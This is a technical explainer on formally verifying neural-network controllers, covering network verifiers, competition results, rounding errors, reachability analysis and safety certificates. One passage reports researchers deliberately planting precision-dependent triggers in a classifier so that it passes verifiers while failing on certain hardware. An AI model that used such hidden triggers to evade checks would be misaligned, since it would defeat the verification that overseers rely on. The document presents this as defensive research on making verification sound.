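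On a simulated car, the same approach raised the number of successful trials from 6,729 to 9,975 out of 10,000. On a quadcopter flying around a sphere, it still produced grazing collisions. Tang and Hauser recommend adding a safety margin around the obstacle or a separate avoidance system.

To prove safety, engineers can split the state space and apply the covering argument within each smooth region. They must then show that either choice is safe near the boundary. They must also keep the classifier from switching its choice, because a car that chose again at every step could alternate between left and right until it reached the obstacle. Tang and Hauser avoid this by committing to a whole path.

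Engineers can also choose an expert that is easier to copy. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains its network on an expert flying without obstacles and uses a separate safety filter to avoid collisions, partly because networks are poor at copying sharp corners in a control rule.

A third option is to stop comparing actions and compare their consequences. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) bounds the worst-case difference between the output of the network's closed loop and that of an ideal reference loop. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, compare the cost J of the network's plan with the lowest possible cost V from the same state. They require

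J − V ≤ a‖x‖² + b

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target. If every step costs at least q‖x‖², with q larger than a, then V falls by at least (q − a)‖x‖² − b after each step. The plant therefore keeps moving towards the target until it is close. Passing an obstacle on the left may cost almost the same as passing it on the right, so this test can accept either plan where a limit on action error would reject one.

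The network's plan must also obey all the limits, so Wang and colleagues add a step that corrects the plan under suitable conditions. They check the inequality with random samples, which covers all but a small share of states. As they point out, this does not by itself guarantee a safe closed loop, because the theorem requires the inequality to hold at every state in the region.

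## How can the worst output of a neural network be computed?

A neural network is a formula with known weights, so a verifier can analyze all the inputs in a region at once. It tries to prove a condition on the output, for example that a torque command never exceeds a limit, or to find a counterexample. Random samples cannot prove that such a condition holds at every state. A proof about the network alone, without a model of the plant, is called open-loop.

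### Why the problem is hard

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming quickly finds its largest output. But the number of possible on/off patterns is enormous. Each of the small ACAS Xu networks has 300 units, which allows 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns. Many of these can't occur for a given region of inputs, but a verifier has to rule them out.

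The problem is NP-complete. Given the on/off pattern of a counterexample, a computer can check it quickly, but an algorithm that always found such patterns quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of those is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can encode this question. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

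ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The outputs of all such units add up to zero only if every clause is true. The inputs must also be kept to 0 and 1, which takes two more units per variable: ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero at a = 0 and a = 1, and positive in between. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 100 test networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables. Their designer already knew the answers, so the networks can expose bugs in verifiers.

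### Finding the maximum of a two-unit network

Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. It computes |x|, so its true maximum is 1.

Interval arithmetic computes the range of each unit separately, ignoring that both units receive the same x. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum y lies between 0 and 2. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but loose, because y could reach 2 only if x were 1 in one unit and −1 in the other.

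Splitting the region at zero fixes this. For x from −1 to 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. For x from 0 to 1, the first outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0. So y ≤ 1 in both halves, which proves the bound for the whole region.

Passing ranges from one layer to the next is an example of bound propagation. In branch and bound, the verifier discards any part of the region where the bounds prove the condition, splits the parts where they don't, and stops if it finds a counterexample.

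Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds by keeping track of x. If a unit's z can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add them, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, with no splitting at all.

The lower bound depends on the slopes. A slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives y ≥ x, which proves only that y ≥ −1. With equal slopes, x cancels again, giving the exact bound y ≥ 0. CROWN, a method from 2018, propagates lines like these through a whole network, and its successor α-CROWN searches for the best slopes. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early gives a looser bound that is still valid.

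Linear relaxation can still give a loose bound. Adding a third unit to the network changes the output to y − ReLU(2x − 1), which never drops below 0 on this region. The best lines over the whole region give a lower bound of only −0.5. Splitting the region at x = 0 and redrawing the lines in each half raises the bound to exactly 0.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on a unit, with one branch for "on" and one for "off". Halving each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network creates 32 parts, but halving each of 3,072 pixel values would create 2³⁰⁷², so splitting on units is more practical for images. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

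### Handing the problem to a solver

Other verifiers treat the network as a set of equations and constraints. Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, adapts the simplex method for linear programming. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and at first ignores the ReLU rule that links them. It then corrects violations of that rule one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only if repeated corrections fail. Marabou, its 2019 successor, accepts more types of network and can divide the work among processors. A newer tool, NeuralSAT, also records combinations of on and off units that prove impossible, so that it doesn't explore them again.

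Mixed-integer programming gives each undecided unit a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If h is the unit's output, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ud, h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and setting d = 0 forces h = 0. A general-purpose solver then searches over the values of d. Units that are always on or always off in the region don't need a d, so verifiers often run bound propagation first to reduce the number of these variables.

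A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Neither alone makes a verifier useful, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete.

| Method | Sound, in exact arithmetic | Complete for ReLU networks | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | Yes | No | Bounds become very loose in deep networks |
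| Linear relaxation (CROWN, α-CROWN) | Yes | No | Each undecided unit adds a gap |
| Branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | Yes | Yes, given enough time | The number of branches can grow exponentially |
| Reluplex and Marabou | Yes | Yes, given enough time | Exponential case splits; little use of GPUs |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes, if the solver is | Yes, given enough time | One 0–1 variable for each undecided unit |
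| Searching for counterexamples | Cannot prove a property | No | A failed search proves nothing |

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) notes that mixed-integer solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness.

### What verifiers can solve today

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verifiers. In the main track of the 2026 contest, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems on 467 networks. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 93.8% of the problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

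| Network and property | Parameters | Inputs | Time per problem | Best share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu: conditions on the advisory | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classifier: same class after rewording | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts: stability and trends | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | About 6 min | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs: same class after small pixel changes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% |
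| Traffic signs: same class after small pixel changes | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Up to 480 s | 80%, all counterexamples |
| VGG-16 photographs: same class after pixel changes | 138 million | 150,528 | About 20 min | 100% |

Verification of ACAS Xu has improved a lot. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

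A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on the VGG-16 network, which has 138 million parameters, but only 80% of those on the much smaller CIFAR-100 networks. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves few units undecided. The CIFAR-100 set also excludes problems that plain CROWN could already prove.

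The overall share solved also depends on the mix of problems. The sentence classifiers account for almost a third of the problems, and without them α,β-CROWN's share falls to 90.9%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation without splitting, solved 46%.

The contest also showed that a sound algorithm doesn't guarantee sound software. The organisers judged that 94 results from NeuralSAT, 58 from a tool called nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such results, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

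Some errors may have gone unnoticed. On a set of vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the set's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere in the contest, so its 200 proofs need an independent check.

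Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is harder, and Ladner and colleagues want future contests to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Certified accuracy is still an average

Researchers often summarise many proofs in one figure, certified accuracy. For each test point, the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every input within distance ε of that point. Certified accuracy is the share of test points that the network classifies correctly and for which this proof succeeds.

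In one VNN-COMP example, a network classified 83.54% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.04% when each colour value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A wider version of the network classified 85.37% correctly, but its certified accuracy was 60.28%.

Those figures also depend on how long the verifier is allowed to run. It ran out of time on 6.58% of the test points for the first network and 14.33% for the wider one, and every timeout counts as a failure. If all the unfinished proofs had succeeded, the wider network would have had the higher figure, 74.61% against 72.62%.

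Each proof covers every input in one small neighbourhood, but certified accuracy is an average over test points. Suppose a controller has five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a verifier proves that the network is correct everywhere within 0.01 of each of 10,000 test points. Each neighbourhood fills at most 0.02⁵ of the input space, so together they fill at most 0.0032%. Even with certified accuracy of 100%, the network could fail almost anywhere in the rest. If the test points come from the expert's runs, the proved neighbourhoods cluster around the states the expert visits.

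For a controller, it is therefore more useful to divide the operating domain into boxes that leave no gaps and prove the condition in every box. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as the number of samples did, but verifiers can use large boxes wherever the bounds are tight enough to prove the condition.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

A verifier can also compute the uniform error bound that an inherited safety guarantee requires, provided that the expert is itself a network. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, merge the two networks into one:

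1. Feed the same input to both networks and run their layers side by side, with no connections between them.
2. If one network has fewer layers, add layers that pass its values along unchanged.
3. Add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other.

The merged network outputs the exact difference between the two, and a verifier can bound that output like any other.

Merging the two networks gives tighter bounds on the difference between their outputs than bounding each network separately. Suppose one network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and its copy computes 0.9 times that. For x from 0 to 1, their outputs range from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 0.9, so separate bounds allow a difference of up to 1. Linear bounds on the merged network are written in terms of the shared x, so they give a difference of x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which is at most 0.1. However, the merged network contains the units of both,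 so its worst output can be harder to find.

Xiang and Shao use the method to compress networks. If the small network's output differs from the large one's by at most ε and stays more than ε inside the safe range, then the large network is also safe. A verifier can therefore check the small network instead, which is easier. They use this to speed up proofs for the ACAS Xu networks.

Many experts are not networks. If the expert is a table that uses the nearest grid point, its output is constant in each cell, so a verifier can compare the network with it one cell at a time. At two seconds per cell, one machine would take almost eight years to check the 120 million grid points in the ACAS Xu table, although the work is easy to divide among many machines. An optimiser does not have such a simple form, and there is no formula for a human driver's actions.

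### A true property that does not prevent a collision

One of the ACAS Xu properties tested with Reluplex covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of the ownship's nose, and flying almost directly towards it. The ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the 45 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in this region, so those networks always advise a turn.

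At those speeds the aircraft close at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. Even the strongest turn, 3 degrees per second, moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The proof is correct, but whatever the network advises, every same-altitude encounter it covers ends in a near collision, with the aircraft passing within 200 feet of each other.

Any turn satisfies the property, even one in the wrong direction. A condition that required only a turn would have held throughout the 54 seconds of right turns in Bak and Tran's tail chase. To rule out a collision, a proof has to start with the aircraft far apart and account for how they move after each advisory.

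### When the deployed program rounds its numbers

Most of these proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed program rounds nearly every result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. The 64-bit format gives 1, and so does the 32-bit format if the subtraction is done first. Software libraries often reorder additions to run faster, so the same weights can produce different outputs on different machines.

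Szász and colleagues used this to attack a network that classifies handwritten digits. They added units that compute sums like these and change the network's answers when a sum comes out differently. One altered network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, which was sensitive to the order of addition, was 0.11% accurate on a GPU when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten.

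They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. All ten configurations detected the network that reacted to the number of images processed at a time, but none detected every attack that depended on precision, and none reliably detected the hardest attack based on the order of addition. This attack did not trigger in any of the eight computing environments they tried, but a milder version triggered in one, and six of the ten configurations missed it. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would still be checking a different calculation from the one on the device.

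These networks were sabotaged, so they don't show whether rounding also matters without an attacker. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on three image classifiers and a certifier whose code had been formally verified. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L for the gap between the top score and each other score, and certifies an image if every gap is larger than Lε.

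Murray found false certificates for all three networks, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary test images found none at the distances normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then added one million to each unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in floating point. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but the search now found false certificates for 24 of them. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

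Ordinary rounding therefore seems to be a small problem for networks like these, but a proof in exact arithmetic can't distinguish a normal network from one with huge values that cancel. Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within ε, and requires a gap large enough to cover that as well. The new certifier takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the false certificates from the earlier tests. The stricter check lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on the CIFAR-10 network, where measuring the network in higher precision before deployment recovers most of the loss. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

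*TAO* (2025), which describes a method for checking network computations across devices, calls propagating rounding-error bounds through deep models impractical and instead bounds the error of each operation separately. Murray's results apply to networks of fully connected layers, a design many controllers use.

For a controller, the simplest precaution is to prove a slightly stricter condition than safety requires. In the one-number plant, the expert tolerates an imitation error of up to 0.5. If rounding can change the network's output by at most 0.000001, a proof that the error in exact arithmetic never exceeds 0.499999 also covers the deployed program. The bound on rounding must hold for the precision and order of operations the device uses. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification to require strong assumptions about the computing environment. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic,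 in which rounding errors are easier to bound.

Engineers can avoid the problem if the network has few enough possible inputs to run one by one, as with Bak and Tran's rounded ACAS Xu states. If those runs use the same software and hardware as the aircraft, and the results are repeatable, the outputs include every rounding error.

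## How can the network and the plant be proved safe together?

A proof about the network alone can be correct while the aircraft still collide, so engineers also try to prove that the network is safe together with a model of the plant. One of the two main methods, reachability analysis, computes every state the closed loop can enter within a fixed time and checks that none is unsafe. The other finds a certificate, a function of the state that meets a one-step condition throughout a region. A certificate can give a guarantee with no time limit.

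### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of starting states at once, whereas a simulation follows only one. At each step, the software works out which actions the network can output for the states in the set, and then which states those actions lead to. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to store, so the software replaces it with a simpler set that contains it, called an over-approximation. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the exact set doesn't either. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is "unknown", because those states may lie outside the exact set.

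Interval arithmetic can greatly overestimate the range of reachable states even in the one-number plant, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with the expert u = −0.7x. If the starting state can be anywhere from −1 to 1, then 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and u between −0.7 and 0.7. Interval arithmetic treats the two as unrelated, so it gives a next state between −1.9 and 1.9. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5, because the action always opposes the state. The error compounds, and after three steps the computed range is −6.86 to 6.86, while the true range is −0.125 to 0.125.

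Splitting the starting set helps. If the software handles three equal pieces of the interval separately, all the computed next states lie between −0.97 and 0.97, inside the safe region. But for a plant with 12 state variables, splitting each axis into three would produce 531,441 pieces.

It is usually better to track how the state and the action are related. A zonotope describes a set with shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Here the state is x = s and the expert's action is −0.7s, so the next state is exactly 1.2s − 0.7s = 0.5s. If the network matches the expert only to within 0.1, its action is −0.7s + 0.1r, where r is a new symbol for the unknown error. The next state is then 0.5s + 0.1r, which lies between −0.6 and 0.6. One step later, with a second error symbol, the range is −0.4 to 0.4. Every step adds symbols, as does every ReLU unit that could be on or off,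 so the software has to merge some of them, which makes the set larger.

A zonotope has flat sides, but many plants bend the set of states as it moves. A Taylor model writes the state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For example, sin x is within 0.0003 of x − x³/6 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. The polynomial keeps the relation between the variables, which is lost only in the small error interval.

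### Why the guarantee ends

Reachability analysis covers only the period for which the software has computed the reachable sets. In one standard benchmark, a car with learned cruise control follows another car that suddenly brakes. Several tools can prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. By the benchmark's equations, the lead car is then still moving at about 23 metres per second and would need about 11 more seconds to stop. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of cruise control must not depend on how long the trip is.

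A finite computation can sometimes give a guarantee with no time limit. If the computed set fits back inside the starting set, as it does for the expert in the one-number plant, the starting set is invariant. For more complicated plants, over-approximation often makes the computed sets too wide to fit.

Engineers can also compute backwards from the unsafe states, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward computation. If the sets computed forwards from the start and backwards from the unsafe states do not overlap at the same time step, no run can lead from the start to an unsafe state. Each computation covers fewer steps, so less error accumulates.

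Disturbances complicate the backward computation. Suppose the one-number loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), where w can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, and the goal is to bring the state within 0.3 of zero in one step. Every start within 0.4 of zero must reach the goal, while a start at 0.8 reaches it only if w is −0.1. Engineers can count only the states that must reach a goal when proving that the plant gets there, but they have to include every state that may reach a danger when proving that the plant avoids it. Backward analysis is also harder to compute because it requires finding all the inputs for which a network gives a certain output. Akinwande and colleagues report a significant improvement over earlier methods.

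### What reachability tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, compares these tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks. The plants have at most 12 state variables, the networks have at most a thousand units, and the required behaviour lasts between 0.4 and 40 seconds.

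Some benchmarks include several controllers or starting conditions, so there are 23 problems in all. For 21 of them, at least one tool reached a result, with 14 proofs and 7 violations. In the benchmarks, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action in between. The table shows selected results for the three tools that model the network this way.

| Task | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
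| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 0.4 s | Violated, 5.6 s | Violated, 1.2 s | Violated, 0.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated, 6.8 s | Violated, 6.1 s | Violated, 1.9 s |
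| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved only for a smaller starting set | Undecided | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

The airplane's controller, trained by behaviour cloning, has to keep the sideways position and three angles between −1 and 1 for two seconds in a simplified model with a mass of one unit. When JuliaReach started every state variable at its highest allowed initial value, the airplane broke the position limit within 0.7 seconds. The model's equations give an initial sideways speed of about 1.27 units a second. At that speed the airplane would have taken 0.79 seconds to reach the limit, so its sideways drift sped up under the network's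 control. Sasaki and colleagues do not report how closely the network matches its expert, so the failure could come from imitation error or from the expert itself.

Behaviour cloning also produced both double-pendulum controllers. The one labelled "more robust" broke its limits and the other did not, but the "more robust" controller had tighter limits (−1.5 to 1.5, against −1.7 to 2), so its failure doesn't show that it is the worse controller.

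An undecided result can be far from a proof or very close to one. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only after shrinking the starting range to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. CROWN-Reach proved it safe over the full range by dividing the range into 1,024 pieces, and CORA proved the same result about a hundred times faster.

No tool settled the docking problem, although the plant has only four state variables and linear equations. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer to its target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed reachable set grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also leaves very little room for over-approximation, since at the corner nearest the target the fastest allowed start has a speed of 0.396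 and the limit is 0.403.

In the navigation task, a robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal. Controllers with standard and robust training both succeed, but the robustly trained one is much easier to verify. Standard training adjusts a network at individual states, while robust training adjusts it for whole sets of nearby states at once. Robust training cut CORA's run time from 412 seconds to 2.3 and the number of pieces CROWN-Reach needed from 640 to 25. JuliaReach and immrax could prove only the robustly trained controller safe.

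immrax's results need separate treatment because the tool assumes the network acts continuously. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that a network acting every 0.05 seconds meets its specification, while immrax found a violation with continuous action. These results don't conflict because they describe different loops. For the attitude of a rotating body, immrax's result is unclear because the report's table lists a violation but its text describes a proof.

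### Certificates without a time limit

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. If g(x) is the next state under the network's control, the condition is

V(g(x)) < V(x) at every state except the target

A ball in a bowl with friction loses energy until it settles at the bottom, and V acts like that energy. For the one-number plant, we can use V = x². Under the expert, g(x) = 0.5x, so V(g(x)) = 0.25x², and V falls by 75% at every step. A state with V ≤ 1 therefore never leaves the safe region. With the contrived network that outputs zero between 0.90 and 0.91, V rises from 0.819 to 1.179 at x = 0.905, so checking a single step reveals the fault.

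A verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks conditions over a box of states, but a falling V doesn't guarantee that the state stays in the box. Suppose the controller is u = −1.7x, so that g(x) = −0.5x, and the box runs from −1 to 0.3. From x = −1, the state jumps to 0.5. V has fallen from 1 to 0.25, but the state is now outside the box, where nobody has checked the condition. Li and colleagues therefore choose a level ρ and check that, for every x in the box,

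V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by at least a set fraction and g(x) is in the box

With ρ = 0.36, the guarantee in this example covers the states between −0.6 and 0.3. The wider box only gives the verifier a simple shape to work on.

Disturbances prevent V from falling to zero. If the loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t) and w can be as large as 0.1, V may rise when the state is within 0.2 of zero. Engineers then prove that V decreases whenever the state is outside this small region and that the state cannot leave the region once inside.

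A barrier function h proves that the state stays in the safe region without requiring it to settle anywhere. It is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. In continuous time, the usual condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0

where α is a positive number. If h is a car's distance to an obstacle and α is 0.5 per second, the car may close in at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. The one-number plant moves in steps, so its condition compares h before and after a step. With h = 1 − x², the expert takes h from 1 − x² to 1 − 0.25x², so h never falls. The controller u = −0.2x holds the state still. It passes this test but fails the Lyapunov test, because x² never falls.

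A loop is contracting if the distance between any two of its runs shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. The expert halves the distance at each step, from |x − y| to 0.5|x − y|. Contraction is useful when the target moves, because a controller that makes all runs converge will bring a drone back to its planned path. Many loops are contracting only under a distance that weights some directions more than others. The weights can vary with the state, and the function that sets them is called a contraction metric.

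### Finding a certificate

For a large network and a nonlinear plant, engineers can rarely write down a suitable certificate by hand, so they often train a second network to serve as one. One common method is counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. Train the controller and the certificate on sample states, with a penalty wherever the certificate's condition fails.
2. Search for a state that breaks the condition, by starting from many states and moving each in the direction that makes the violation worse.
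3. If this search finds nothing, run a verifier such as α,β-CROWN on the whole region.
4. Add any counterexamples to the training data, retrain, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the verifier has proved the condition everywhere.

A counterexample may reveal a bad certificate instead of a bad controller. For the loop g(x) = −0.5x used earlier, the trained certificate might be x² for positive x but only 0.1x² for negative x. From −1, the state moves to 0.5 and the certificate rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The controller is fine, because the state is getting closer to zero. Adding this state to the training data raises the certificate for negative x. Once the factor for negative x is between 0.25 and 4, the condition holds everywhere.

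The loop may never finish because the controller is unsafe, the certificate network is too small, or the verifier's bounds are too loose. Failing to find a certificate therefore doesn't show that a controller is unsafe.

Another method produces the proof during training. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and a contraction metric together for a simulated quadrotor with 10 state variables. Their training loss is a bound on the worst violation anywhere in the region, so a loss of zero proves that the region contains no violations. They began with a region 1% of the full size and enlarged it each time the loss reached zero. The final region allows positions up to 10 metres from the centre and speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, with tilts up to 22.5 degrees. The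 whole process took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

The way engineers write a formula affects whether they can prove it, for the same reason that interval arithmetic gave 1.9 instead of 0.5. In one example from Harapanahalli and colleagues, a certificate requires an expression to be zero or less. The software bounds the multiplied-out form between −5.75 and 1.5, which is too loose to prove this. It bounds the factorised form between −5 and 0, which is enough. The last part of the check takes 1,024 calculations for ten state variables, and that number doubles with each additional variable.

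The quadrotor's guarantee is quick to compute but limited. In the learned metric, the distance between the drone and its planned path halves about every seven seconds. But the metric can weight some directions up to 50 times as heavily as others in squared distance, so the ordinary distance, which combines positions, speeds, thrust and angles in one number, could grow by a factor of seven before it shrinks. The guarantee also requires a margin around the planned path that lies entirely inside the region, because nobody has proved that every run stays there. Some simulated runs left the region, though the controller brought them back. Harapanahalli and colleagues list a proof that runs stay inside, and limits on the control inputs, as future work.

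### Reusing a proof about safe actions

For some plants, control engineers have already proved which actions are safe, and a method called VerSAILLE makes use of those proofs. In the one-number plant, an action keeps the next state between −1 and 1 if

−1 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 1 − 1.2x

This range of permitted actions is called a control envelope. Any controller whose actions always stay within it, whether a formula, a person or a network, is safe for all time. The only remaining step is to prove that the network's output lies in the envelope for every x from −1 to 1. This is an open-loop condition, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the plant through time.

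At x = 0.905, the envelope runs from −2.086 to −0.086. The contrived network outputs zero there, so it fails. A network that computes u = −2.2x passes, because it turns x into −x at every step. The uniform error bound would have rejected this network, because its error relative to the expert reaches 1.5, three times what the expert tolerates. The envelope accepts every safe action, including those far from the expert's.

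Teuber and colleagues work in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about programs that control physical systems. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts with an envelope and a proof that it keeps the plant safe through any number of control cycles. For cruise control, the envelope always allows full braking, and allows other actions only when the distance and closing speed meet certain conditions. VerSAILLE then turns the envelope into a formula that relates the network's inputs to its outputs. If the network satisfies the formula at every state in an invariant set, the closed loop is safe for all time.

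These formulas usually contain squares and products, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A second method, Mosaic, handles the difference:

1. Replace each curved boundary with straight pieces that err on the side of caution.
2. Divide the inputs into regions with simple linear conditions, and run an existing verifier on each region.
3. Around any counterexample, find the region in which the network is linear.
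4. Check the original curved condition exactly in that region, to see whether the counterexample is real or only a result of the approximation.

They tested it on networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. Each previous advisory has its own network, with 270 ReLU units. The test covered the networks' full input range for an intruder in level flight, with 6 to 40 seconds left before the aircraft meet.

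Two of the eight networks passed, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. The "do not climb" network passed only because of the exact check in step 4. The other six failed, with the first counterexample found after 2 to 83 minutes. Listing all the counterexamples took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network and produced between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of failure. In one case, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network then advises a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

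Having two safe networks does not make the whole system safe, because each advisory determines which network acts next, and an encounter can pass from a safe network to an unsafe one. The analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories. When Teuber and colleagues looked at intruders that climb or descend, they found counterexamples for the two safe networks as well.

The ARCH-COMP tools examined smaller networks for the same task, over ten seconds and with one fixed pilot strategy at a time. If the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved safety for two of four initial descent rates and found violations for the other two. If the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, only the slowest descent was safe. These proofs do not cover a pilot who varies the response, whereas VerSAILLE's condition must hold for every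 pilot response the envelope's model allows.

Teuber and colleagues also used VerSAILLE to check a network they had trained to steer a simulated airship in random wind. The network performed very well on average, but the verifier proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. They had not noticed the problem before verifying the network.

The method depends on a good envelope, because a safe network can fail the test if the envelope is more cautious than necessary. Teuber and colleagues had verified networks with up to 270 ReLU units this way, and they say that a shortage of networks that are safe for all time is holding back further case studies.

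### Repairing a controller that fails

A counterexample shows engineers where a controller fails, but a change that fixes one state can break another. Suppose they try to repair the contrived network by subtracting 0.7 from its output at every state, which changes only one number in the network. From x = 0.905, the next state becomes 0.386 instead of 1.086. But at x = −0.9, the action falls from 0.63 to −0.07, and the next state is −1.15, which is outside the safe region.

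Subtracting 0.1 makes the network safe for all time, because every state from −1 to 1 then leads to a state between −0.6 and 0.992. But a developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would pick the unsafe one, because on evenly spread test states the subtraction lowers the agreement rate from 99.5% to zero and raises the mean absolute error from 0.0032 to 0.102.

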